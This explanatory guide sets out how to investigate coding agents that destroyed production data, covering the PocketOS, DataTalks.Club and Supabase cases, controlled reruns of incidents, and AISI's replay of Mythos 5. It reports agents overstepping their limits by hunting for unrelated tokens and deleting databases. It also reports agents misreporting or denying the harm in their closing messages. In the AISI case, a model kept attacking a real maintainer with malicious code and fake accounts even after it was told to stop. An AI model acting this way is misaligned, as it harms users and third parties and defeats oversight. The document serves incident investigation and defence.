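Automatic approval modes replace some of the user's decisions with a software check. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, a separate model checks whether the user authorised an action, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, this model wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

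Withholding tool output from a checker makes it harder for a malicious web page or file to influence the check, but it also removes evidence of many hazards. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the note about the shared database is in a file whose contents the checker wouldn't receive, so it would have no basis for flagging `make test`. In the junction case, the checker could have read the script if the agent had written it through a tool call, but it couldn't have read a folder listing that showed the 614 links.

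An investigator should also find out who chose the approval mode. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity who lost the contents of a hard drive says that automatic execution was on by default. If so, writing that the user had waived approval would be misleading.

Users who want a check that doesn't depend on anyone paying attention can write a *hook*, a small program that the scaffold runs before each tool call. In Claude Code, a hook can still block a tool call when the user has switched off permission prompts, according to *Claude Code Digest* (2026). Hooks can also fail silently. Yan describes a "demo mode" for screen sharing that switched off one user's hooks and permission rules for three days, while the built-in diagnostic found nothing wrong. Testing with a harmless command that the rules forbid would have revealed the problem.

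## Trace the access and the separation between test and production

When no safeguard stops a destructive command, the damage depends on what the agent's credentials let it access. A *credential* is anything that proves an identity to another system, such as a password or a *token*, a string of characters that a program sends with its requests. People often describe this part of a failure as "over-broad access granted by the user". It is usually easy to establish that the access was wider than the task needed, but people often only assume that the user decided to give it to the agent.

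To check, an investigator can take the harmful step in the trace, identify the credential behind it and answer five questions:

| Question | Where the answer usually is | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the credential? | The issuing service's list of tokens and its sign-in log | A platform may have issued it without the user asking |
| What was it for? | Its name and creation date, and the scripts that normally use it | If the agent used it for something else, the agent may have gone beyond its task |
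| What could it do? | The issuer's record of its scope, copied before anyone revokes it | A narrower credential might have blocked the harmful step |
| Where did the user keep it? | The tool call that first read it | The user may have handed it to the agent, or the agent may have come across it |
| Did the user know its reach? | The page for creating it and the documentation, as they were then; the user's earlier messages | Accepting a risk is different from not knowing about it |

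The last question, whether anyone warned the user, is the hardest to answer because the user who lost the database and the company that issued the token each have good reason to give the answer that avoids blame. A message or screenshot from before the incident is better evidence than either side's statement.

If no trace survives, the pattern of damage can help identify the tool and then the credential. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an investigation in which every group of tables managed by Prisma, a toolkit for changing databases, was empty. Another group in the same system, maintained by an internal agent framework, still held months of data. A command that dropped the whole database would have destroyed both, so the investigators concluded that a Prisma command had done the damage. They then looked for the condition that had let such a command reach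 production. This kind of evidence doesn't identify who used the tool.

### Granted, inherited, set by default or found

Some users deliberately give the agent the address and password of the production database and ask it to work there. In these cases, it is accurate to use the usual explanation that the user gave the agent too much access, at least if the task needed less.

In other cases the agent inherits access from the user's account. The user chose to start the agent but may not have considered everything the account can reach. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, mentions a request about one database field that ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's `.env` file, from which programs read their settings, pointed at production, and the tool didn't check this.

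A platform can also set the access by default, as Replit did with its shared database. An agent can also find a credential that nobody gave it by searching the files on the computer where it runs. In both cases, access described as "granted by the user" may be access that the user never decided to give.

An agent that can read every file on a laptop can use every token stored there. When estimating risk beforehand, it is sensible to assume that whoever starts the agent has in effect granted it all of those tokens, and Salomon and colleagues' idea of effective authority supports this view. After a failure, however, the repair depends on how the agent got its access. A user who granted too much can grant less next time, but a user whose agent picked up a forgotten token needs to remove tokens from the computer or keep the agent away from them.

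### PocketOS: a token for web addresses deletes a database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

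The agent, part of the code editor Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Crane had not asked it to delete anything. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

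The backups disappeared too, and the newest one Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say this took 30 minutes once they were in contact. That figure leaves out most of the outage. Crane had written to Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The nine-second deletion described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is very probably this one. If so, the guide's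 statement that nobody could recover the backups is out of date.

In Railway's blog reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's computer and used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about what tokens Railway offered. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that users cannot restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project, which users can narrow to one environment. Railway also offers logins for outside apps, with permissions that the user approves. Crane's token covered the whole account, the widest scope available.

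Abdelwahab concludes that "the right scope existed", but admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane does seem to be wrong about environments. But apart from the logins for outside apps, the options on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, not what it can do there. If Crane was managing the web addresses of live services, he needed a token that worked in production, so a staging token would have protected the data but wouldn't have worked for the job. As far as Abdelwahab's description goes, even a token restricted to production could have deleted the production volume.

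Crane says he did not know the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had. Abdelwahab's admission supports him. But Cooper told ABC News that the agent was "granted a fully permission API token". Railway's *Changelog #0288* instead describes a token that the agent "found on a developer's machine", which matches both detailed accounts. The agent therefore had this access because Crane created and stored the token, Railway's process made the widest scope the easiest to choose, and the agent found the token.

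Both sides agree that the deletion was too easy. Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once and needed no confirmation. Cooper calls this a "legacy endpoint", which suggests a leftover that few customers used. But Abdelwahab writes that the API had always run commands immediately and that customers' automated scripts relied on this.

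The accounts differ more on the backups. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that the request made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Since the data was recovered, a usable copy must have existed somewhere, but Crane could not see or restore it himself and had to depend on Railway.

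Neither account explains why a repair in staging affected production. In its "confession", the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. An investigator should check which environments used that volume, which Railway's records should show. If staging and production shared it, the fault lies partly in the environment, and even a token restricted to staging might have deleted the data. If each had its own volume, the agent chose the wrong one and the account-wide token let the request through.

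Crane also blames Cursor, because the agent broke the safety rules in its system prompt and in PocketOS's project files. But the rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive *Git* commands, and deleting a volume is not one. The project rules may have been broader, but Crane does not quote them. He also cites Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop commands from altering production. He doesn't say whether they were switched on or whether the agent needed approval to run the command, so readers can't tell whether a hard control failed or was never there.

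ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article contains no reply from either. Anthropic had described similar behaviour before the incident. It warned in the system card for Opus 4.6, its February 2026 report on the model's tests, that the model was "at times overly agentic" and took risky actions without asking first. It judged that none of the issues it had found was serious enough to be concerning. Another Anthropic report on the model, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal trials. Anthropic also keeps a log of misbehaviour by its internal agents, which includes attempts to change the structure of a production database. This evidence makes it more plausible that the model's tendencies contributed to the incident at PocketOS, but it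 doesn't establish whether another model would also have used the token.

Within days, Railway changed the API so that users can undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, however it was requested. Railway also now delays deleting backups. These changes make recovery much faster but do not prevent the deletion, so PocketOS would still have gone offline. Abdelwahab promises to look again at how users create tokens. The post also promotes a feature called Guardrails, but its only two policies at the time restricted public network access and would not have blocked this request.

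In September 2026, Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced that isolated virtual machines for coding agents were generally available. Railway does not link them to PocketOS, but an agent confined to one could not have read a token on a developer's computer unless someone had copied it in. Users can connect these machines to their existing databases, so the isolation depends partly on each user's setup.

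### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

At DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses in data engineering, the agent already had access. The community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, had told Claude Code to work in his account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving a new website to AWS with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record of the systems it manages in a *state file*. If the file is missing, Terraform tries to create everything in the description, even systems that already exist. The command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the file lists.

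Grigorev already used Terraform for the platform that held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He added the new website to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep the two separate.

He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls expecting five or six new resources and seeing a plan for a hundred. The agent had already started to create them because he had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file.

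| Stage | What the state file listed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the evening | Nothing, because the real file was on the old computer | Terraform began to build a second copy of everything |
| Clean-up | Probably only the new duplicates | The agent deleted duplicates individually with AWS's own command-line tool |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The production platform | The agent ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted production |

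The agent had suggested `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one, and it probably would have been if run a little earlier. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing file contributed by leading to the clean-up, but deleting production also required the old state file to be restored and a command to then act on everything in it.

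Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault". He had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform and on backups he had never fully tested, and the database had too little protection against deletion. He told Rootly that he did not blame Claude. But he said that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run the command. That is a good reason to count the agent's conduct as a contributing cause. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so it could have listed the contents of the state file before destroying anything.

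It is less clear whether Grigorev approved the command. He writes in his post that he did not stop the agent, while Rootly's summary of the interview refers to a command "he approved". He probably gave no formal approval, because the permission prompts were off. His timeline also mentions an "auto-approve" command, which suggests that Terraform's own confirmation prompt was off too. It is probably fairest to say that the agent announced the command and Grigorev let it run, unaware that the state file had changed.

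Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but the automatic snapshots had been deleted with the database. He told Rootly that AWS deletes them along with a managed database. In his own post, he reports that AWS support found an explicit instruction in the request to delete everything. An investigator would need to see the logged request to tell whether the deletion came from an AWS default or an option in Grigorev's Terraform setup, because the two would need different fixes.

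Grigorev upgraded his support plan to get a quick response, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support found a snapshot that he could not see in his account. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. As at PocketOS, the data survived because the hosting company had a copy that its customer did not know about, so it is worth asking the provider about hidden copies before describing a loss as permanent.

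Grigorev thinks his most important fix was moving the state file to shared online storage, which would have prevented the duplicates and therefore the clean-up. But this does not make `terraform destroy` any safer, because the file now lists production from the start. To guard against that command, he relies on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Anyone with enough access can still switch off deletion protection from the command line. He also gave the new website its own Terraform project and now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, with a nightly test that restores one.

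### Supabase and Prisma: production used as a scratch database

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and lost the data within about ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reproduces the opening of the developer's Reddit post. Most of the details come from Antipov's retelling of the post in a Russian news report, and nobody else appears to have published the logs.

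The developer had connected the agent to the database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of that structure. For some comparisons, Prisma uses a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved changes. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's address.

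Prisma deleted all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of changes. Two tables disappeared because the folder had no record of them. This supports the explanation, since a command that only emptied the tables would have left all 22 in place. The losses included user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

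Here, "granted by the user" accurately describes the access. It is harder to judge whether that access was too broad, because a read-only login would have blocked the deletion but also the repair to the database's structure. It would have been safer to let the agent make its changes in a copy of the database.

The tool also contributed. Madden explains that Prisma empties a shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and that the documentation can only warn users not to enter the address of their real one. He calls such cases "tool failures" rather than agent failures. He was promoting a new version of Prisma that needs no shadow database, so he had an interest in presenting the problem as solved, but he was also admitting that earlier versions had a dangerous design. He acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that has the production password from connecting directly and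 running any command. Both the tool's design and the agent's access can therefore be contributing causes. In the four-part division, a tool like this belongs to the environment, because it deleted data during an ordinary comparison.

The developer complained that less capable models had never wiped the database. That is weak evidence against Opus 5, because the scaffold had changed along with the model: the developer was trying Claude Code for the first time. The earlier models may not have had the same access either.

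### How separate test and production really were

An investigator should ask whether anything the agent could use during development could also change production. Many teams would consider two databases enough separation, but they are not separate if one token or one Terraform state file can delete both. Grigorev, for example, had separate development and production databases but managed both through the same state file.

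An investigator can safely trace the agent's access by listing the credentials it could reach and using read-only requests to see which systems each one covers. A credential that can read a system may not be able to delete it, so the investigator also needs the issuer's record of each credential's permissions.

At PocketOS, a separate token for staging would probably not have prevented the deletion alone, because the agent went looking for another token to carry out its plan. The production token would also have needed to be stored where the agent could not read it.

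| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Supabase project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the access | The agent found a token that Crane had made for another purpose | Grigorev told the agent to work in his AWS account | The developer connected the agent to production |
| State of separation | Staging existed, but the token reached production too | Separate databases, one state file | The agent worked directly on production |
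| What the agent could have checked | Which environment used the volume | What the state file listed after the archive was unpacked | Whether the shadow database's address was production's |
| What limited the loss | Railway's copy of the data | AWS's hidden snapshot | Backups and data held elsewhere |

The headline "An agent running a Claude model deleted a production database" would fit all three cases. The AI Incident Database's title for the PocketOS case names Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6 but not Railway. It correctly identifies what deleted the database but omits how the agent could reach production.

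A fair finding on access for PocketOS is that the agent used a credential nobody had given it for the task, and that the credential could do more than its owner knew. At DataTalks.Club, the owner knowingly let the agent work in his account but did not know that the state file now pointed at production. In the Supabase case, the developer deliberately gave the agent access to production, and the agent used that access to run a tool that deletes data without requiring confirmation.

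A fix for one case can be useless in another. Keeping the agent away from stored tokens would probably have saved PocketOS's database, but it wouldn't have helped the Supabase developer, who had given the agent direct access to production. Deletion protection would probably have stopped `terraform destroy` from removing Grigorev's database, but it might not have helped the Supabase developer, because Prisma wiped the tables without deleting the database itself.

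## Test the suspected cause by running the incident again with one thing changed

An investigator who has read the trace, checked the safeguards and traced the access usually has several suspected causes but doesn't know how much each one mattered. To test one, the investigator rebuilds the incident on an isolated computer, runs an agent in it many times, and repeats the runs in a copy that lacks only that cause. If the harm is common with the cause in place and rare without it, the suspicion was right, at least for that agent in that rebuild.

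Wang and colleagues reran 96 reported incidents with one thing changed, using a system they call ROGUE-AI. Others had replayed an incident's recorded commands against a set of safety rules, which tests only the commands. Because a coding agent's failure involves a choice by a model, the test has to have a model make that choice again several times.

### Turn the report into a claim

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim with five parts. For the Replit deletion, they are:

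| Part | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair a broken search in a demo application |
| Environment | A code repository under a code freeze |
| Hazard | The test suite uses the production database |
| Action | The agent runs the tests |
| Harm | The production records disappear |

The harm rate with the hazard minus the rate without it estimates τ_M, the hazard's effect on a given model. A report's claim that the hazard causes harm holds for that model if τ_M is above zero, so the same report can be right about one model and wrong about another.

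ROGUE-AI's builders are AI agents that fill the gaps in a report with neutral defaults and mark each default. They must not add a rule, a prohibition, pressure or a hint that the sources lack, because any of these could change the decision under test. Even a tool's name can be a hint, since an agent that sees a tool called `delete_prod_db` may well guess what the experiment is about. The check for such additions caught 66 of the 80 forbidden sentences that the team planted.

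### Build the matched control

A *matched control* is a copy of the rebuild that lacks only the suspected cause. In the Replit control, the user still reports the broken search, the code freeze still applies and `make test` is still the obvious way to check a repair. The only difference is that the tests create their tables in a temporary database. A control without any tests would be much less useful, because the agent would have no reason to run `make test`.

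ROGUE-AI requires five conditions:

| Condition | What could go wrong otherwise | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can reach the hazard | Every model looks safe because none could do harm | A scripted reckless agent must cause the harm |
| The harm needs the hazard | Harm with another origin counts towards the hazard | Reckless runs in the control must cause no harm |
| The copies differ only in the hazard | A second difference, such as a changed prompt, explains the result | Code compares the files, tools and prompts |
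| Ordinary work leads to the hazard | The harm comes from an artificial push | A model from another vendor walks through the task |
| The rebuild follows the report | The experiment tests a different claim | A card ties each element to a sentence in the report |

If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm rates is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuild. The other two concern whether the rebuild resembles the reported incident, so a rebuild can meet the first three and still be a poor guide to what happened at Replit.

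After each session, a program inspects the files and database rows and records whether the harm occurred. It ignores the agent's closing message, since agents often omit or deny harm. All sessions run offline with synthetic data and fake credentials, so the agent can't damage anything real.

The harm depends on the hazard, so a control run without the hazard should produce almost no harm however the agent behaves. Finding little or no harm there mainly confirms that the team built the experiment correctly. How often an agent causes harm with the hazard present is more informative, because a cautious agent could still have avoided the harm.

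### Rule out chance

For the Replit rebuild, Wang and colleagues give an exact count only for the control, where 0 of 15 sessions were harmful. They report that "about half" of the sessions with the shared database were harmful, so this calculation assumes 7 of 15. The estimated effect is 7/15 − 0/15, or about 47 percentage points.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the hazard made no difference. In that case, the 7 harmful sessions would fall at random among all 30. The number of ways to choose 7 sessions from 30 is 2,035,800, and in 6,435 of them all 7 come from the 15 sessions with the hazard:

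p = C(15,7) / C(30,7) = 6,435 / 2,035,800 ≈ 0.003

This probability is the whole one-sided p-value, because no split could be more extreme in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce a result this extreme about three times in a thousand, which is good evidence that the shared database raised the harm rate in the rebuild.

Three runs per condition are too few to draw a conclusion about a single model. Even the strongest possible result, harm in all three runs with the hazard and in none of the three without it, gives a p-value of 0.05. Wang and colleagues ran most conditions three times per model and pooled the results from five models. An investigation of one incident needs more runs of the model involved.

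They call a claim *supported* if p stays below 0.05 after a correction for testing many claims at once. They call it *suggestive* if the harm occurred but p did not meet that threshold, and *not reproduced* if no session with the hazard ended in harm. After 15 harmless runs, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 20%, and after 30, about 11%.

### Results from 108 rebuilds

The five models were Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, luna and sol. Across the 108 rebuilds, they caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna had the lowest rate with the hazard, causing harm in 64 of 357 sessions, compared with 1 of 549 control sessions.

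The pooled results supported 32 claims and were suggestive for 23. Another 51 did not reproduce, and two rebuilds had no control. In follow-up runs, older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, caused the harm in 23 of the 51 without any change to the rebuild. Another 16 reproduced after repairs, which were also made to the controls. Three of the 16 needed only more turns, and eight needed a product detail that the report had left out.

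In the remaining 12 rebuilds, no model ever caused the harm, so Wang and colleagues report reproducing 89%. This is the most generous count, because it includes mistakes that only older models make. The 55 supported or suggestive claims, about half of the rebuilds, better indicate whether current agents would still cause the harm.

The outcomes were stable across repeated runs. GPT-5.6-luna ran 15 of the rebuilds 30 more times each. It caused harm again in every rebuild where it had done so before, and caused none in the others. None of the 600 control sessions ended in harm. In all 33 sessions of one rebuild, GPT-5.6-luna deleted files recursively through links, the same kind of mistake as in the loss of 48,000 files on Windows.

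Building the same incident twice gave less consistent results. A second AI agent rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33, but the two versions agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents. The control was also faulty in seven of the rebuilds that reproduced the harm, so part of the measured difference may come from the control. Basing a finding about one incident on a single rebuild would therefore be risky. A second rebuild is cheap, since Wang and colleagues put the full cost of one at $3.28, including the runs on all five models.

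### Change one part at a time

The same rebuild can test each of the suspected causes. The investigator changes one part and leaves the rest alone:

| Suspected cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Environment | Give the tests a temporary database |
| Permissions | Use a login that cannot delete production tables |
| Scaffold | Run the same model in another scaffold, or add an approval step |
| Model | Run another model in the same scaffold |
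| User's request | Remove the time pressure, or the words that ask for the harmful step |

Changing the model made a surprisingly large difference in the Replit rebuild. GPT-5.6-luna wiped the records in none of its 66 sessions, GPT-5.6-sol in none of three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Most of the wiped databases behind the "about half" figure therefore probably came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

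This is consistent with the finding that differences between models explain only 2% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between rebuilds explain 75%. The 2% reflects how far the models' averages differ across all 108 rebuilds. If one model does better on some rebuilds and worse on others, those differences largely cancel out in the averages. They are counted instead in the remaining variance of roughly a quarter, together with the noise from having only three runs.

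The 2% also depends on which models the team chose. All five were in current use, and older models caused harm in 23 rebuilds where none of the five did. Newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models on the same rebuilds. The variance split is a good reason to look at the surroundings first, but it can't replace rerunning the incident with a different model.

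To test the scaffold's role, Wang and colleagues ran two of the models in commercial coding agents, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Both agents ran without approval prompts on ten rebuilds of destructive actions. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and all six harmful sessions came from the same rebuild. In that rebuild, Apple's iCloud stores a user's documents, and the computer holds only placeholders for them. The agent copies the placeholders and then deletes the originals. The placeholders passed the user's check, and neither model noticed the problem.

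In the Replit rebuild, both products stopped and asked for permission because of the code freeze. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wiped the records in one of three sessions in the researchers' own simple scaffold, but did so in none of three in Claude Code. The scaffold might explain the difference, but with only three sessions in each, it could easily be chance.

You can test whether a missing safeguard was the cause by adding it and running the incident again. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, the five models caused no harm in 135 sessions. This is close to a best case, because the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, whereas Claude Code's real users approved 93% of permission prompts. Confirmation also seems to reduce how many tasks get finished. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it and 94 of 234 without any defence, though the second figure comes from a different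 mix of rebuilds.

Technical limits, such as blocked commands and narrower credentials, held harm to 2–5% of sessions. In a rewritten scenario where the same action took a different form, harm rose to 10–43%. An investigator testing a proposed block should therefore also try other commands with the same effect.

### Rerun only the harmful step

Rerunning whole sessions shows what matters on average. To explain particular sessions, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful ones and cut each off just before the first harmful step. They then had the same model generate the next step five times from the unchanged context, and five more times after each of several single edits. For example, one edit removed the user's request for the harmful step, and another added a warning about the hazard to the last tool output.

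An edit counted as identifying a cause if it at least halved the harm, the confidence intervals did not overlap, and a neutral note of the same length in the same place did not have the same effect. One session can have several causes:

| Result | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The task asked for the step: removing the request or its pressure prevented harm | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard: a warning prevented harm, whether early or late | 53 |
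| The agent needed the rule from the user: restating it prevented harm | 32 |
| The agent followed text from a third party who was not an attacker | 21 |
| The agent followed an attacker's text | 13 |
| A warning worked only in the last tool output before the step | 6 |
| A warning worked only in the first tool output | 19 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway: no edit prevented harm | 42 |
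| Rare slip: the model seldom repeated the step | 14 |

Of the 208 sessions, 118 had at least one cause that an edit could remove, and 62 of those had two or more. The task's request or an unseen hazard was among the causes in 94 of the 118. Another 34 sessions fit none of the descriptions.

The 42 sessions in which no edit helped are the strongest evidence here of a fault in the model. Even a warning directly before the step made too little difference to count as helping. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 22 of these sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 15, while GPT-5.6-luna had none. If the agent in an incident ran on a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash, better information would probably not have been enough.

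The label is somewhat too harsh, though, because with only five repeats on each side, the confidence intervals separate only if the unchanged step causes harm all five times and the edited step never does. A warning that cut the number of harmful runs from five to one would not meet that standard. Some of the 42 agents may therefore have been less stubborn than the label suggests, and some of the 34 unexplained sessions may have had causes too weak for the test to detect. An investigator with only one incident to explain can run 30 or 50 repeats, which would reveal much smaller effects.

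With a saved trace, an investigator can do the same for a real incident. In the invented invoicing example, the investigator could restart the run just before step 5, with an added line showing that `DATABASE_URL` points to the live database. If the agent no longer runs the reset script, the missing address was a cause. To test the earlier mistake, the investigator could restart just before step 2 with a clearer time-zone message. Both tests need a simulated shell or an isolated copy, since the agent may well run the script again.

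### Warnings worked better than rules

Wang and colleagues also tried single changes over whole sessions. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 rebuilds in which it had already caused harm at least twice in three runs, so the harm rates are much higher than in the full set:

| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
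| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The neutral note shows that extra text alone made little difference. In the Replit rebuild, the full warning states that the tests drop the production database. Full warnings worked best on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5%), compared with 58% when the note gave the hazard but not its consequence.

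A model that has been told the tests use the production database has most of the information it needs to infer the danger. If it acts carefully only when the note adds that the tests will delete the data, it failed to work out that consequence itself. The harm is then partly the model's fault, even though better documentation would have prevented it.

Restating a rule helped much less. This fits Lemkin's complaint that the Replit agent kept breaking code freezes however often he repeated them, possibly because a freeze forbids changes and an agent may not treat running the tests as a change. A warning about the consequence removes that ambiguity. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and many users learn of it only after the loss.

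### What the Replit rebuild can establish

The rebuild supports the general claim that an agent doing ordinary work can destroy live records if its tests share the production database, and that a separate test database prevents this. It is much weaker evidence about what happened in the Replit deletion on the night of 17–18 July 2025. The agent's own account, as Gizmodo summarises it, doesn't involve a test suite. Lemkin may not have asked for a search repair that night, and the rebuild used models from 2026.

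A second rebuild could test the other explanation. A query would wrongly return no records, the code would no longer match the database tables, and the project would contain a `db:push` script. In the control, the script would change a separate development database. If agents destroyed live records in both rebuilds but in neither control, the argument that the shared database caused the loss would no longer depend on which command the agent ran. Both rebuilds should use the model from the incident if it is still available.

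A rebuild that fails to reproduce the harm doesn't refute the report. The deletion at DataTalks.Club certainly happened, and Grigorev described it in detail. Yet Wang and colleagues list 12 sessions for a rebuild with `terraform destroy` and an old state file, and the agents caused no harm in any of them. The report may have left out details that mattered, or the failure may be rare. A failure that happens once in a thousand sessions would rarely appear in so few runs, but it could happen every day in a product with many users.

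A model may also have read about a famous incident in its training data, which could affect how it behaves in the rebuild. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each rebuild, the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. The harm recurred about as often in those 12 as in the others, so recognising the incident probably had little effect on the overall results.

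### A replay from the original record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had better evidence when it investigated an incident of its own, including the full trace and the original model. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the most severe run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. The case differs from an accidental deletion, but it shows what an investigator can do with this evidence.

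Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, cut that run off just before the model submitted the code. They had the scaffold summarise the work so far, as it normally does in long sessions. They then edited the summary to include up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the replies to the model's tool calls.

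The clarifications did not reduce how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. The team ran it 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, and with all 16 it continued in every run. When the team added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This is almost the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found, which was that stating the consequence worked better than restating a rule. One likely reason is that the harm fell on different people. A coding agent that deletes its user's records has usually spoiled its own task, so a warning also helps it do the job. Mythos 5 was using the attack to complete its task, and the victim was a stranger. Another possible reason is that the prohibition named the exact action, whereas a code freeze doesn't mention `make test`. These explanations are guesses, because neither team varied these features.

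Mythos 5's answers to questions did not reliably predict its actions. When the team questioned it separately after about four clarifications, it said more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and outside the test, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Most of the other models in the experiment showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though the size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. This is another reason not to treat an agent's explanation after an incident as an account of why it acted.

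Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the person was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for a coding assistant as a sign that the testers had planted the project, although many real developers have such a file. The team identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The team acknowledges that it has only indirect evidence that training caused this pattern.

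The original summary had described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", which could have misled Mythos 5 after the scaffold shortened its context. The team replaced these words with neutral ones before every replay, and the model still attacked. The original wording was therefore not necessary for the attack to continue, though it may have helped the model reach that point.

### What the replay could not test

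A replay that starts just before the harmful step can't show how likely the agent was to get there. Mythos 5 had already planned the attack when each replay began, and it continued in every one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 original runs, or about 21%. Wang and colleagues' edits at the harmful step have the same limitation.

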